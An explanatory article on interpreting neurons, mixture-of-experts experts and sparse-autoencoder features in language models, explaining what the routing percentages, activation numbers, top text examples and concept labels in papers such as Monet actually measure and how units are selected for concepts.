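# Reading activation percentages, text examples and concept labels in sparse and mixture-of-experts language models

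## What are neurons, experts and features, and why are they shown with text examples?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To learn how it makes these predictions, researchers often pick out one small part of the network, label it with a concept, and list under the label short text excerpts on which that part was highly active. This practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through components that a person can understand.

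Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, printed eight such lists to illustrate a family of language models of that name. Under the heading "U.S. States", the fifth row reads:

> Va (78.57%) (...) ICHMOND, Va. - The cl (...)

"Va" is the piece of text the model was processing. The percentage is a routing score, roughly the weight the model gave to this part's output at that point. The rest is context, cut off on both sides, so Richmond is missing its R and the last word stops after two letters. On its own, this row shows only that the score was high at one occurrence of "Va" in one web text. Other rows in the list highlight pieces of Dakota, Iowa, New York, Nevada and New Mexico. A reader who sees these rows listed together is likely to conclude that this part of the model, number 73,329 of the 262,144 in its layer, deals with American states, as Park and colleagues do.

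### Tokens, neurons and experts

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments such as "Va" and "owa" (from Iowa). The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token's vector separately.

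The feed-forward block expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, typically four times as wide, and then projects it back down. One coordinate of that hidden layer is a neuron. Each neuron i has a fixed input vector kᵢ and a fixed output vector vᵢ, both learned in training. The block takes the dot product of kᵢ with the incoming vector x and applies a simple non-linear function φ, and the resulting number is the neuron's activation on that token. Leaving out constant terms, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the whole block as a sum over its neurons:

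output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = φ(kᵢ · x)

A neuron's input vector determines when it is active, and its output vector determines what it then adds to the model's running computation.

A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward networks side by side, the experts, where an ordinary layer has one. A further component, the router, scores the experts for each token and selects a few of them. Only those run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

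y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not select. If the router selects experts 2 and 7 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the layer's output is 0.7 E₂(x) + 0.3 E₇(x). In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) used this layer in language models with up to thousands of experts, aiming to increase capacity with little extra computation. With about the same computation per token, a model with 4,096 experts reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 24% lower than one with four experts that always ran. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), such models can use only 2 to 15% of their parameters on any one input.

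An ordinary expert contains a whole hidden layer of neurons. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that a mixture-of-experts layer can be rewritten as one very wide feed-forward block. This block contains the neurons of all the experts, each scaled by its expert's routing weight, and most of them are zero at any given token. A label on an expert therefore covers many neurons, each of which might deserve its own label.

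Features, by contrast, belong to a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on activations recorded from a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector x as a few active features out of a great many. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the encoder computes the feature activations as f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W, b and c are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activation, so most of the fᵢ are zero on any given token. Each dᵢ is a direction in the model's activation space, and a feature is one such direction together with its activation. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to a small model with 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with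 512 to 131,072 features. The reconstruction is never exact, which Park and colleagues give as a reason for building their fine-grained experts into the model from the start.

### Superposition and the appeal of sparsity

The usual reason for using a second network, rather than the neurons themselves, is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A one-phrase label is an adequate description only of a monosemantic unit, which responds to a single concept.

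The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. (The literature also calls these properties "features", whether or not an autoencoder has found them.) For example, a network with two neurons might need to represent three properties. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the network might space three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. When one property is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −½, and a ReLU removes that error. When two properties occur together, each reads as ½, and the network has lost information. The arrangement works well as long as the properties seldom occur together, which is true of most specific topics in text. However, it makes the neurons harder to interpret, because with three directions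 and only two neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one property.

On this account, sparsity should help. A very wide layer has enough neurons to give each property its own, and neurons interfere with each other less when few are active at a time. Yang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known, and scoring how well single neurons predicted properties of the board. A model with a hidden layer 16 times as wide as its input scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder on a narrower model of similar total size. Making activations sparser usually raised the score too, though the most extreme sparsity was not always best.

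Bricken and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic view. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons that mixed concepts. To explain this, they describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is active only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is active on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will favour the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower. This argument does not depend on superposition, and it is evidence against the idea that a sparse architecture alone guarantees units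 that each represent one concept.

Researchers again disagree about how much superposition explains in real language models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the canonical image examples came from architectural flaws and weak tools, and that most remaining cases are neurons that have grown into neighbouring meanings. One such neuron began with "iy", came to cover "diy", and then "do it yourself". Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the vector that passes between layers but not in the neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty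 times as many as the smallest. These disagreements concern the cause and extent of polysemanticity. Even *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, grants that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### A toy model in which the right labels are known

Nobody has a list of the properties that a real model represents. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) avoids this problem by using artificial data. Each input is a vector of independent properties, each of which is zero with a fixed probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network must compress the input into a hidden layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. In the mixture-of-experts version, a router picks which experts compress the input. Because each coordinate of the input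 is one known property, one can read directly from the weights which properties an expert represents and how much their representations overlap.

The main comparison used 100 properties and 20 hidden dimensions in total. A dense network, in which everything runs on every input, had all 20 dimensions in one block. The other networks divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Chaudhari and colleagues computed the number of properties represented per dimension, where a value above one indicates superposition. The dense network had the highest value, and the value fell towards one as the number of experts rose, because properties routed to different experts cannot interfere with each other. The dense network's reconstruction error was lower than the others' by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, but the gap narrowed with more experts. Monet has a very large number of experts because of a similar expectation that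 more experts will reduce superposition.

In a second experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with ten experts each and counted the properties that each of the 1,000 experts represented without superposition. Under ordinary random initialisation, 461 experts had none, 387 had exactly one, and 152 had two or more. Experts with exactly one such property seem the best candidates for a label, but the router chose such an expert on only 18% of the inputs that contained its property, compared with 9.6% of inputs overall. The figure rose to 67% when the property was the only one present. A label could therefore describe an expert's weights correctly and still poorly predict when the router selects it, because real inputs contain several things at once.

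These numbers can't be assumed to hold for language models, because the study's properties are independent and synthetic and its routing is simpler than in practice. The study also uses "monosemantic" to mean only "with little superposition", which doesn't require each neuron to respond to a single property. Two properties can have perpendicular directions, and so not interfere, while each neuron still responds to both. For trained language models, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports cleaner neurons inside experts than in dense models, whereas Lasy and colleagues argue that a whole expert typically covers a collection of unrelated topics.

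### How units came to be named from their top examples

Language-model researchers took the practice of listing top examples from computer vision. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) describes the method in nearly its present form. It computes a chosen unit's activation on about ten million image regions, sorts the regions by activation, and displays the highest. The method needs no labelled data and no theory of the network, which largely explains why it spread. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) applied it to routing and showed the 16 speech samples with the highest gating value for each combination of experts.

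*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single units in image networks with random mixtures of units and found no difference between them by several methods of unit analysis. If the images that most activate a random mixture also look coherent, then coherence is weak evidence that the network uses a particular unit for a particular concept.

The practice then moved to text. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found cells in character-level models that kept track of quotation marks, brackets and line length. Two years later, Shazeer and colleagues published a direct forerunner of Monet's figure. For three of the 2,048 experts in a translation model, they sorted the inputs of a training batch by routing weight and showed the words around each top position. One column is mostly about speed,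 with "rapidly", "swiftly" and "fastest", but it also contains "static" and "recurrent". *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) added human annotators, who read the training passages with the highest activation for a given neuron and wrote down the patterns they recognised. For almost every neuron in the sample, a small set of patterns covered most of the passages. Bricken and colleagues used the same format for sparse autoencoders and published examples for every feature of 90 trained autoencoders. By 2025, when Park and colleagues made the Monet figure, readers in the field could interpret it without instruction.

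### Activity, meaning and effect

A label like "U.S. States" compresses several claims, and evidence for one of them need not carry over to the others.

The claim about activity is that the unit is active on mentions of American states and little else. Counting can settle this, given a large sample of text and a rule for what fits the label. Ten top examples don't provide such a count. Bricken and colleagues did the count for a feature they interpreted as representing Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

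A claim about meaning goes further, because it singles out one of the descriptions that fit the unit's activity as the concept the unit represents. Many of the rows in Monet's list have the form of a city, a comma and a state, as in news datelines and postal addresses. "Place name that completes an address" would fit those rows as well as "U.S. States" does. Other rows, such as one with "South Dakota and western Iowa", favour the published label. Choosing between two such descriptions requires texts that fit one but not the other.

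Another claim is that the unit changes the model's output in a way that fits the label. The unit's activity does not prove this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it, and an automatically written description of its activity does not mention "John" at all, even though it has a single, simple effect on the output.

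Monet's list doesn't show how an expert affects the model's output. In all three rows for "Va", the next character is a full stop, so the rows could come from an expert that supplies knowledge about Virginia or from one that only makes a full stop more likely after an abbreviation.

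## What does the percentage next to an example measure?

Monet's percentages are routing scores, but other papers and websites print similar-looking numbers that come from different calculations. Monet's percentages also have a complication that is missing from the caption.

### How Monet builds 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

Storing hundreds of thousands of separate experts takes a lot of memory. Park and colleagues calculate that one million single-neuron experts would need 4.3 billion parameters in every layer of a model whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions. Monet therefore stores two sets of 512 half-experts in each layer. Any half from one set can join any half from the other, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible experts.

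The design has two versions. In the horizontal version, half i holds the input vectors of a few neurons and half j holds a matching number of output vectors. Together they compute

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ φ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

where Uᵢ contains the input vectors, Vⱼ contains the output vectors, and bᵢ and cⱼ are learned constants. In the vertical version, each half brings half of the expert's neurons and produces half of the coordinates of its output.

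Each expert in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which the "U.S. States" list comes from, has 16 neurons. Because experts share halves, the layer needs only 512 × 16 = 8,192 neurons in total. That is four times the model's 2,048 dimensions, the typical width of an ordinary feed-forward block. Monet therefore gets its large number of experts by recombining a normal number of neurons. In the horizontal version, 512 experts share the same 16 neurons and differ only in what they add to the output when those neurons are active.

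In the sample code in Park and colleagues' public repository, half i and half j form expert number 512i + j, counting from zero. If the published lists use the same numbering, expert 73,329 consists of half 143 from one set and half 113 from the other, and it shares one half with each of 1,022 other experts.

### From two weights to one score

Monet's router has several heads, which are parallel copies of the same mechanism with separately learned weights. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has eight. For each token, every head scores the 512 halves in each set, keeps the highest scorers, and converts their scores into weights with a softmax. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. For head h, the routing score of expert (i, j) is the product of the weights of its two halves:

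gₕᵢⱼ = g¹ₕᵢ × g²ₕⱼ

If a head gives a weight of 0.9 to each half, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, close to the 81.43% at the top of the "U.S. States" list, where the highlighted token is the end of "Dakota". Of the remaining 19%, 9% goes to experts that pair half 143 with a different half, 9% to experts that pair half 113 with a different half, and 1% to experts that contain neither. Multiplication also turns moderate weights into low scores. If each half receives 0.5, as much as all its alternatives combined, the expert's score is only 25%.

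High scores partly result from how Park and colleagues trained the model. They added a penalty, the ambiguity loss, that pushes every head to concentrate its weight on one half in each set. The loss is the average gap between 1 and the largest weight in each softmax. At the setting they adopted, the ambiguity was 0.497, so the largest weight averaged about 0.50. The leading expert in a head would then typically score near 25%, far below the rows around 80%.

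Another version of the model was trained with a setting five times as high. This setting also controls a penalty on uneven use of the experts. The ambiguity fell to 0.260, which implies an average largest weight of 0.74 and a leading score of roughly 55%. Average performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed, at 0.502 compared with 0.510. Two models of nearly equal ability could therefore have very different percentages because of one training constant.

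### What "Group 5" refers to

Each list has a group number and an expert number above it. The "U.S. States" expert is in Group 2, and an expert that Park and colleagues label "Chemical Compounds" is in Group 5. A group is four consecutive layers that share the same router scores, which the router computes once. A model with 24 layers has six groups, and the 4.1-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers, has eight. Computing new scores in every layer would have increased the smaller model's size from 1.465 to 1.767 billion parameters, with almost no effect on its benchmark average (0.511 instead of 0.510).

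Park and colleagues number the groups from 1 to 6 in their tables, which makes Group 5 layers 17 to 20. However, MonetLLM's *codemonet-vd-1.4B-100BT-hf*, the download page for a sister model trained on computer code, has six files of examples and six of routing records, numbered 0 to 5. If the group numbers in the lists came from such files, Group 5 would be the last four layers, 21 to 24. A Group 0 or a Group 6 in the published lists would show which numbering they use, but neither appears. Counting from 1 is the more natural reading because it matches the paper's tables.

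Every layer has its own half-experts, so "Group 2 / Expert 73,329" and its label, "U.S. States", refer to four small networks, one in each of four layers. Because the layers reuse routing scores, these networks always receive the same score, but they don't necessarily add similar things to the output.

### How a score can exceed 100%

One of Monet's lists, under the heading "Cartilage", begins with scores of 104.00%, 100.48% and 100.07%. These three scores can't be from a single head, although Park and colleagues say in the caption that the printed number is gₕᵢⱼ, the single-head score. That score is the product of two softmax weights, neither of which can exceed 1, so it can't exceed 100%. Rounding might explain 100.07%, but hardly 104.00%.

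The printed number must therefore combine several heads. An average over heads could not exceed 100%, and neither could the highest score among them. A sum could: if one head gives the expert 0.81 and another gives it 0.23, the total is 1.04. The sum is also the natural quantity to report, because the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. The expert's output Eᵢⱼ(x) is the same for every head, so its total share in the layer's output is

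(g₁ᵢⱼ + g₂ᵢⱼ + … + g₈ᵢⱼ) Eᵢⱼ(x)

and the sum in brackets is the number by which the model really multiplies the expert's output.

In the repository's sample code, Park and colleagues multiply the two softmax weights within each head, add the results over the eight heads, and count the experts whose total exceeds 1%. This offers some support for the inference that the published lists also show sums over heads. The inference is fairly safe, but the code only counts active experts and may not have produced the lists.

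If it is correct, the scale in the 1.4-billion-parameter model runs from 0 to 800%, because each of the eight heads distributes 100% among the experts. The 81.43% for "Dakota" is then about a tenth of the total weight the router assigned for that token. The larger model has twelve heads, which distribute 1,200%. The first score in its "Electromagnetism" list, 95.27%, is higher than the score for "Dakota" but only about 8% of the total. In the published lists, only the three rows for cartilage exceed 100%, and none comes near 800% or 1,200%, which suggests that the heads rarely concentrate their weight on the same expert.

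The sample code also indicates roughly how many experts share the remaining weight. For the phrase "City and County of San Francisco", Park and colleagues report 102 experts above the 1% threshold on "County", 67 on "Francisco" and only 11 on "of". A list like "U.S. States" shows one expert's score on each token, while dozens of others may contribute to the same output.

### Routing percentages in ordinary mixture-of-experts models

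In more conventional models, the router gives each complete expert one score, and the layer uses the k experts with the highest scores. The same scores can still yield different percentages. The Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts*, an introduction to these models, describes a router that applies the softmax to all the experts' scores and then selects the top k. Yang and colleagues select the top k first and apply the softmax only to those experts' scores.

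Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and uses the top two. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. A softmax over all four gives the two selected experts weights of 7.39/12.11 = 61% and 2.72/12.11 = 22%. A softmax over only the selected two divides by 10.11 and gives 73% and 27%. In both cases the leading expert has e times the weight of the other, about 2.7 to 1. But 61% and 22% add up to only 83%, so the layer's output is smaller with the first method. Dividing each of these two weights by their sum also gives 73% and 27%.

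Which convention a model uses also affects which text examples appear at the top of a list. The next table compares expert 1 on two tokens:

| Token | Scores of experts 1 to 4 | Weight of expert 1, softmax over all | Weight of expert 1, softmax over the selected two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 61.0% | 73.1% |
| B | 2, 1.5, −3, −3 | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Expert 1 has a score of 2 on both tokens. A softmax over all experts gives it a slightly higher routing weight on token B, because experts 3 and 4 get almost no weight there. A softmax over only the selected experts gives it a much higher weight on token A, because the second-highest score is lower there. The order of these tokens in a list of top examples sorted by routing weight therefore depends on which softmax the model uses.

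The range of possible percentages also depends on the convention. When a layer selects two experts and applies the softmax only to those two, the leading expert always receives at least 50%, however poorly it suits the token. With only one selected expert, this convention always gives 100%, so the percentage carries no information. A softmax over 64 experts can give the leading expert less than 2%.

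A routing weight also depends on what the router compares. In Yang and colleagues' MoE-X, the router favours experts that it estimates will have few active neurons. It bases this estimate on the average and spread of each expert's input weights, without running the expert. A weight of 70% in MoE-X thus means that the expert is estimated to be sparser on the token than the other selected experts. The formula also restricts each score to the range from −1 to 1, so with two selected experts, the higher weight cannot exceed 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Monet's formula has no such limit, so a single head can give an expert nearly 100%.

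### Activations, densities and other dashboard numbers

Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features have activations that don't depend on a router. A feature's raw activation is zero or positive and has no fixed maximum, so a value of 6 is hard to interpret without knowing the same feature's values on other tokens. It also can't be compared directly with a 6 from another feature, because the scale is partly arbitrary. With a ReLU, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doubles every activation but leaves the block's output unchanged. The same applies to features, unless training fixes the lengths of their direction vectors.

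Dividing each activation by the highest value the unit reaches in a text sample gives a percentage that is easier to read. If the maximum is 6, a token with an activation of 4.5 gets 75%. The top example always gets 100%, even if the unit is only ever weakly active. The percentages also depend on the sample. If a larger sample contains a token with an activation of 9, the first token drops from 75% to 50%, although its activation is still 4.5.

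Monet's scores are not scaled to each list's maximum, since the "U.S. States" list begins at 81.43% and a list headed "Bay Areas" begins at 48.20%. One list from the code model does begin at 100.00%, for the word "from" at the start of a Python import, and seen alone it would look like a list scaled to its maximum. A single Monet head gives an expert 100% whenever the head keeps only one half in each set, because a softmax over one item is always 1.

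Activation density is the percentage of tokens in a text sample on which a feature is active, so it describes the whole sample rather than a single token. Neuronpedia, a website with pages for individual features, shows a density of 0.041% for one feature of the model Llama 3.1 8B. The page gives the sample size as 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature would be active on roughly 1,290 of them. A token on which the feature is barely active counts as much as the one on which it is strongest. Density also depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. The Monet sample code uses a total routing score of 1%, and a lower threshold would give higher densities.

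The average density of a layer's units is the number of active units per token divided by the total number of units. On the seven tokens of the San Francisco example (including a marker for the start of the text), an average of 55 of Monet's 262,144 experts are active, or 0.02%. DeepSeekMoE, a more conventional model, uses 6 of its 64 routed experts in each layer, according to *MoE Lens*, so its experts are active on 9.4% of tokens on average. An expert that is active this often is unlikely to respond only to something as narrow as American states.

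The same Neuronpedia page also lists numbers next to individual words, such as 0.10 beside both "typical" and "example". These words are in the list of positive logits, the tokens whose scores as the next token the feature would raise most directly, so the numbers are not activations on those words. The page's written label, "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", describes the texts on which the feature is active, not its effect on the output.

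Some feature pages also show a score that evaluates the feature's label and is easy to misread. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, an automatically written label may have a score of up to 100, which a language model helps to calculate. A label could score 90 on a feature that is active on 0.041% of tokens and has an activation of 3 on the token in view, and none of these three numbers could be calculated from the others.

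### How much an expert adds to the output

A routing weight is only one of the two factors that determine an expert's contribution. The layer adds gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x) to its output, so the size of the contribution is

gᵢ(x) × ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

where ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. An expert with a weight of 60% and an output of length 0.5 contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Another expert with a weight of only 20% but an output of length 4 contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, more than twice as much. Researchers who want to label an expert by its influence on the model may therefore prefer to rank its examples by contribution size.

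How often the two rankings disagree is an empirical question. *MoE Lens* reports that in DeepSeekMoE, the output of the expert with the highest weight comes close to the prediction of the whole layer. Routing weight therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to which expert matters most in that model, and the reversal in the example would be the exception. However, this result concerns only one model, whose routing differs a good deal from Monet's.

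The size of an expert's contribution doesn't account for its direction. Two experts that contribute vectors of length 0.8 in opposite directions cancel each other, and a long vector may point in a direction that barely affects the next word.

### A single number for each neuron

For a neuron inside an expert, there are two numbers to consider: its own activation and the routing weight of its expert. When Yang and colleagues rewrite the layer as one very wide feed-forward block, they combine the two exactly. Let aᵢ be the list of neuron activations in expert i, and let Wᵢ be the matrix of their output vectors, so that Eᵢ(x) = Wᵢaᵢ. The output of a layer with M experts is then

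y = Σᵢ gᵢWᵢaᵢ = [W₁ W₂ … W_M] × (g₁a₁, g₂a₂, …, g_M a_M)

The long list on the right is the hidden layer of the wide block.

Suppose a layer has four experts with three neurons each, and the router selects expert 2 with a weight of 0.7 and expert 4 with a weight of 0.3. The activations are (2, 0, 1) in expert 2 and (0, 5, 0) in expert 4. The wide hidden layer then has twelve values:

(0, 0, 0, 1.4, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0)

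The two neurons have activations of 5 and 2 within their experts, but their values in the wide layer are almost equal, at 1.5 and 1.4, because the router gave much less weight to expert 4, which contains the first neuron. Ranking text examples by the neuron's own activation will therefore produce a different list from ranking them by the weighted value.

The zeros have two causes. The middle neuron in expert 2 ran but had an activation of zero because its input vector did not match the token. The neurons in experts 1 and 3 never ran, and some of them might have been highly active on this token if the router had selected their experts. A zero is therefore weaker evidence about what a neuron responds to in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense model.

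Monet's horizontal version does not fit this scheme exactly. In it, 512 experts share one group of 16 neurons but apply different output vectors to the activations, so there is no single routing weight by which to multiply a neuron's activation.

### Why none of these numbers is a probability of the concept

The Vector Institute uses the term "routing probabilities", as do Park and colleagues in their repository, and it can be misread as the probability that a concept is present. Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so they have the form of a probability distribution, but the distribution is over experts. The label "U.S. States" played no part in training, and changing it to "place names in addresses" would leave every percentage in the list the same, so the percentages can't express confidence in the label.

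To find out how likely a token with a score of about 80% is to be part of a state's name, one would have to collect many such tokens and count how many are. The result might be 99% or 60%, and it would be a separate measurement from the score. The same is true of every other number discussed here.

| Number | Range | Comparable with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet's routing score | 0 to 100% for one head; up to 800% if summed over eight heads | The same expert's score on other tokens; other experts' scores in the same group and model | How large the expert's output is |
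| Routing weight, softmax over all experts | Between 0 and 100%; the selected weights add up to less than 100% | Weights in the same layer | How large the expert's output is |
| Routing weight, softmax over the selected experts | Between 0 and 100%; always 100% if the layer selects one expert | Weights of the other selected experts on the same token | How close the unselected experts came |
| Raw feature activation | 0 upwards, with no fixed maximum | The same feature's activation on other tokens | Whether the value is high for this feature |
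| Activation scaled to the unit's maximum | 0 to 100% | The same unit's values in the same text sample | Whether the unit is ever strongly active |
| Activation density | 0 to 100% of tokens | Densities measured on the same sample with the same threshold | On which tokens the unit is active, and how strongly |
| Positive or negative logit | Any number | Other tokens in the same feature's list | On which texts the feature is active |
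| Score of a written label | Up to 100 on Neuronpedia | Scores calculated by the same method | How active the unit is on a given token |
| Contribution size | 0 upwards, with no fixed maximum | Other experts in the same layer on the same token | The direction of the contribution and its effect on the next word |
| Neuron activation times routing weight | 0 upwards for ReLU neurons | The same neuron's values on other tokens | Whether a neuron at zero would have been active if its expert had run |

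## How is a neuron or expert chosen to represent a concept?

Researchers can start from a unit, read its top examples and name what the examples have in common. They can also start from a concept, collect texts with and without it, compute a statistic for every unit and choose the unit with the highest value. Park and colleagues started from concepts when they looked for Monet experts on biology or toxic language. They explain how they sorted the rows in the "U.S. States" list for expert 73,329, but not how they found that expert.

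A unit's top examples are evidence of what it responds to, at least when it is highly active. Ranking units for a concept instead gives evidence of which unit best separates texts with the concept from the comparison texts, but some unit always ranks first, even if none represents the concept.

### Difference in mean activation

The simplest statistic compares averages. Let P be the set of tokens or texts with the concept, N the set without it, and aᵢⱼ the activation of unit j on item i. The score of unit j is

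sⱼ = (1/|P|) Σ_{i in P} aᵢⱼ − (1/|N|) Σ_{i in N} aᵢⱼ

The researcher keeps the k units with the highest scores and trains a probe on them, which is a small classifier that predicts from their activations whether the concept is present. A common form is σ(w₁a₁ + … + w_k a_k + b), where the weights w and the constant b are learned and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one unit's activation.

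Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained such probes for more than 100 properties of text, including its language and the tense of its verbs, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared several ways of choosing the neurons by the probes' F1 on texts kept out of training:

| How the neurons are chosen | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Running time (seconds) |
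|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Choosing a single neuron by difference in means works as well as using methods that take a hundred times as long. A probe on eight random neurons reaches 0.755, so a fairly good probe on several neurons is weak evidence that any one of them represents the concept.

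Studies rank the methods differently. In the table, choosing neurons by their probe weights works worse than choosing them by the difference in means when one neuron is used, but better when eight are used. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports the reverse, with probe weights working better for few neurons and the difference in means generally overtaking them between five and ten. That study used concepts that tend to occur together, which may explain the disagreement.

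The difference in means depends on each unit's scale, which is partly arbitrary. Suppose neuron A averages 5 on texts with the concept and 4 on texts without it, with a standard deviation of 10, while neuron B averages 0.6 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Neuron A has the larger difference, but neuron B separates the texts far better. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between the two groups by the variation within them, although using it made almost no difference in the table.

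This method is still used for sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) selects the features with the largest absolute difference on the training prompts, so a feature that is less active when the concept is present can also rank highly. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) does the same and notes that normalising by each feature's mean activation would be more robust.

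### Average precision

Another approach is to treat the unit itself as a detector. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, represented each concept by 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and a larger number, up to 1,000, that don't. For every unit, they took the highest activation in each sentence and sorted the sentences by it. The unit's average precision is

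AP = (1/n) Σ (number of concept sentences down to rank r) / r

where the sum runs over the ranks r of the n concept sentences. If there are three such sentences, at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. A perfect detector scores 1.

Suau and colleagues ranked 414,720 units of GPT2-L in this way. They call the top ones "expert units", although GPT2-L is a dense model without a router. Their concepts were word senses, so they could search separately for "lead" the metal and "lead" the advantage in a race.

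Rescaling a unit doesn't change its score, because the score uses only the order in which the unit ranks the sentences. The score does depend on the share of sentences that contain the concept. A unit that ranks them at random gets about 0.5 if half contain the concept, but about 0.09 if 100 out of 1,100 do. Taking the maximum over a sentence also favours long sentences, which give a unit more chances to reach a high value. If the concept sentences are longer on average, a unit can score above chance without responding to the concept.

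### Mutual information and entropy

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation a reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present, which b records as 0 or 1:

I = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of a and b, and it is zero when the two are independent. This measure can detect a unit that has medium activations on text with the concept and high or low activations on other text, which a difference in means might miss. It is harder to compute because activations are continuous, so their probabilities have to be estimated.

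For categories such as languages, a common measure is the entropy of a unit's activity across the categories. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, fed models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language they studied. For each neuron, they computed the share pₖ of tokens in language k on which its activation was above zero. They then divided these shares by their sum, which gives p′ₖ, and calculated

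LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

With seven languages, language activation probability entropy (LAPE) ranges from 0 for a neuron active in only one language to ln 7 ≈ 1.95 for a neuron equally active in all of them. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE.

A low LAPE doesn't guarantee that a neuron belongs to a single language. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other six languages has a LAPE of 0.75. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens, 60% of Spanish tokens and no others has a lower LAPE, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which extends the measure to autoencoder features, points out that neurons shared between languages still count as language-specific. In the largest Llama 2 model, about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlapped.

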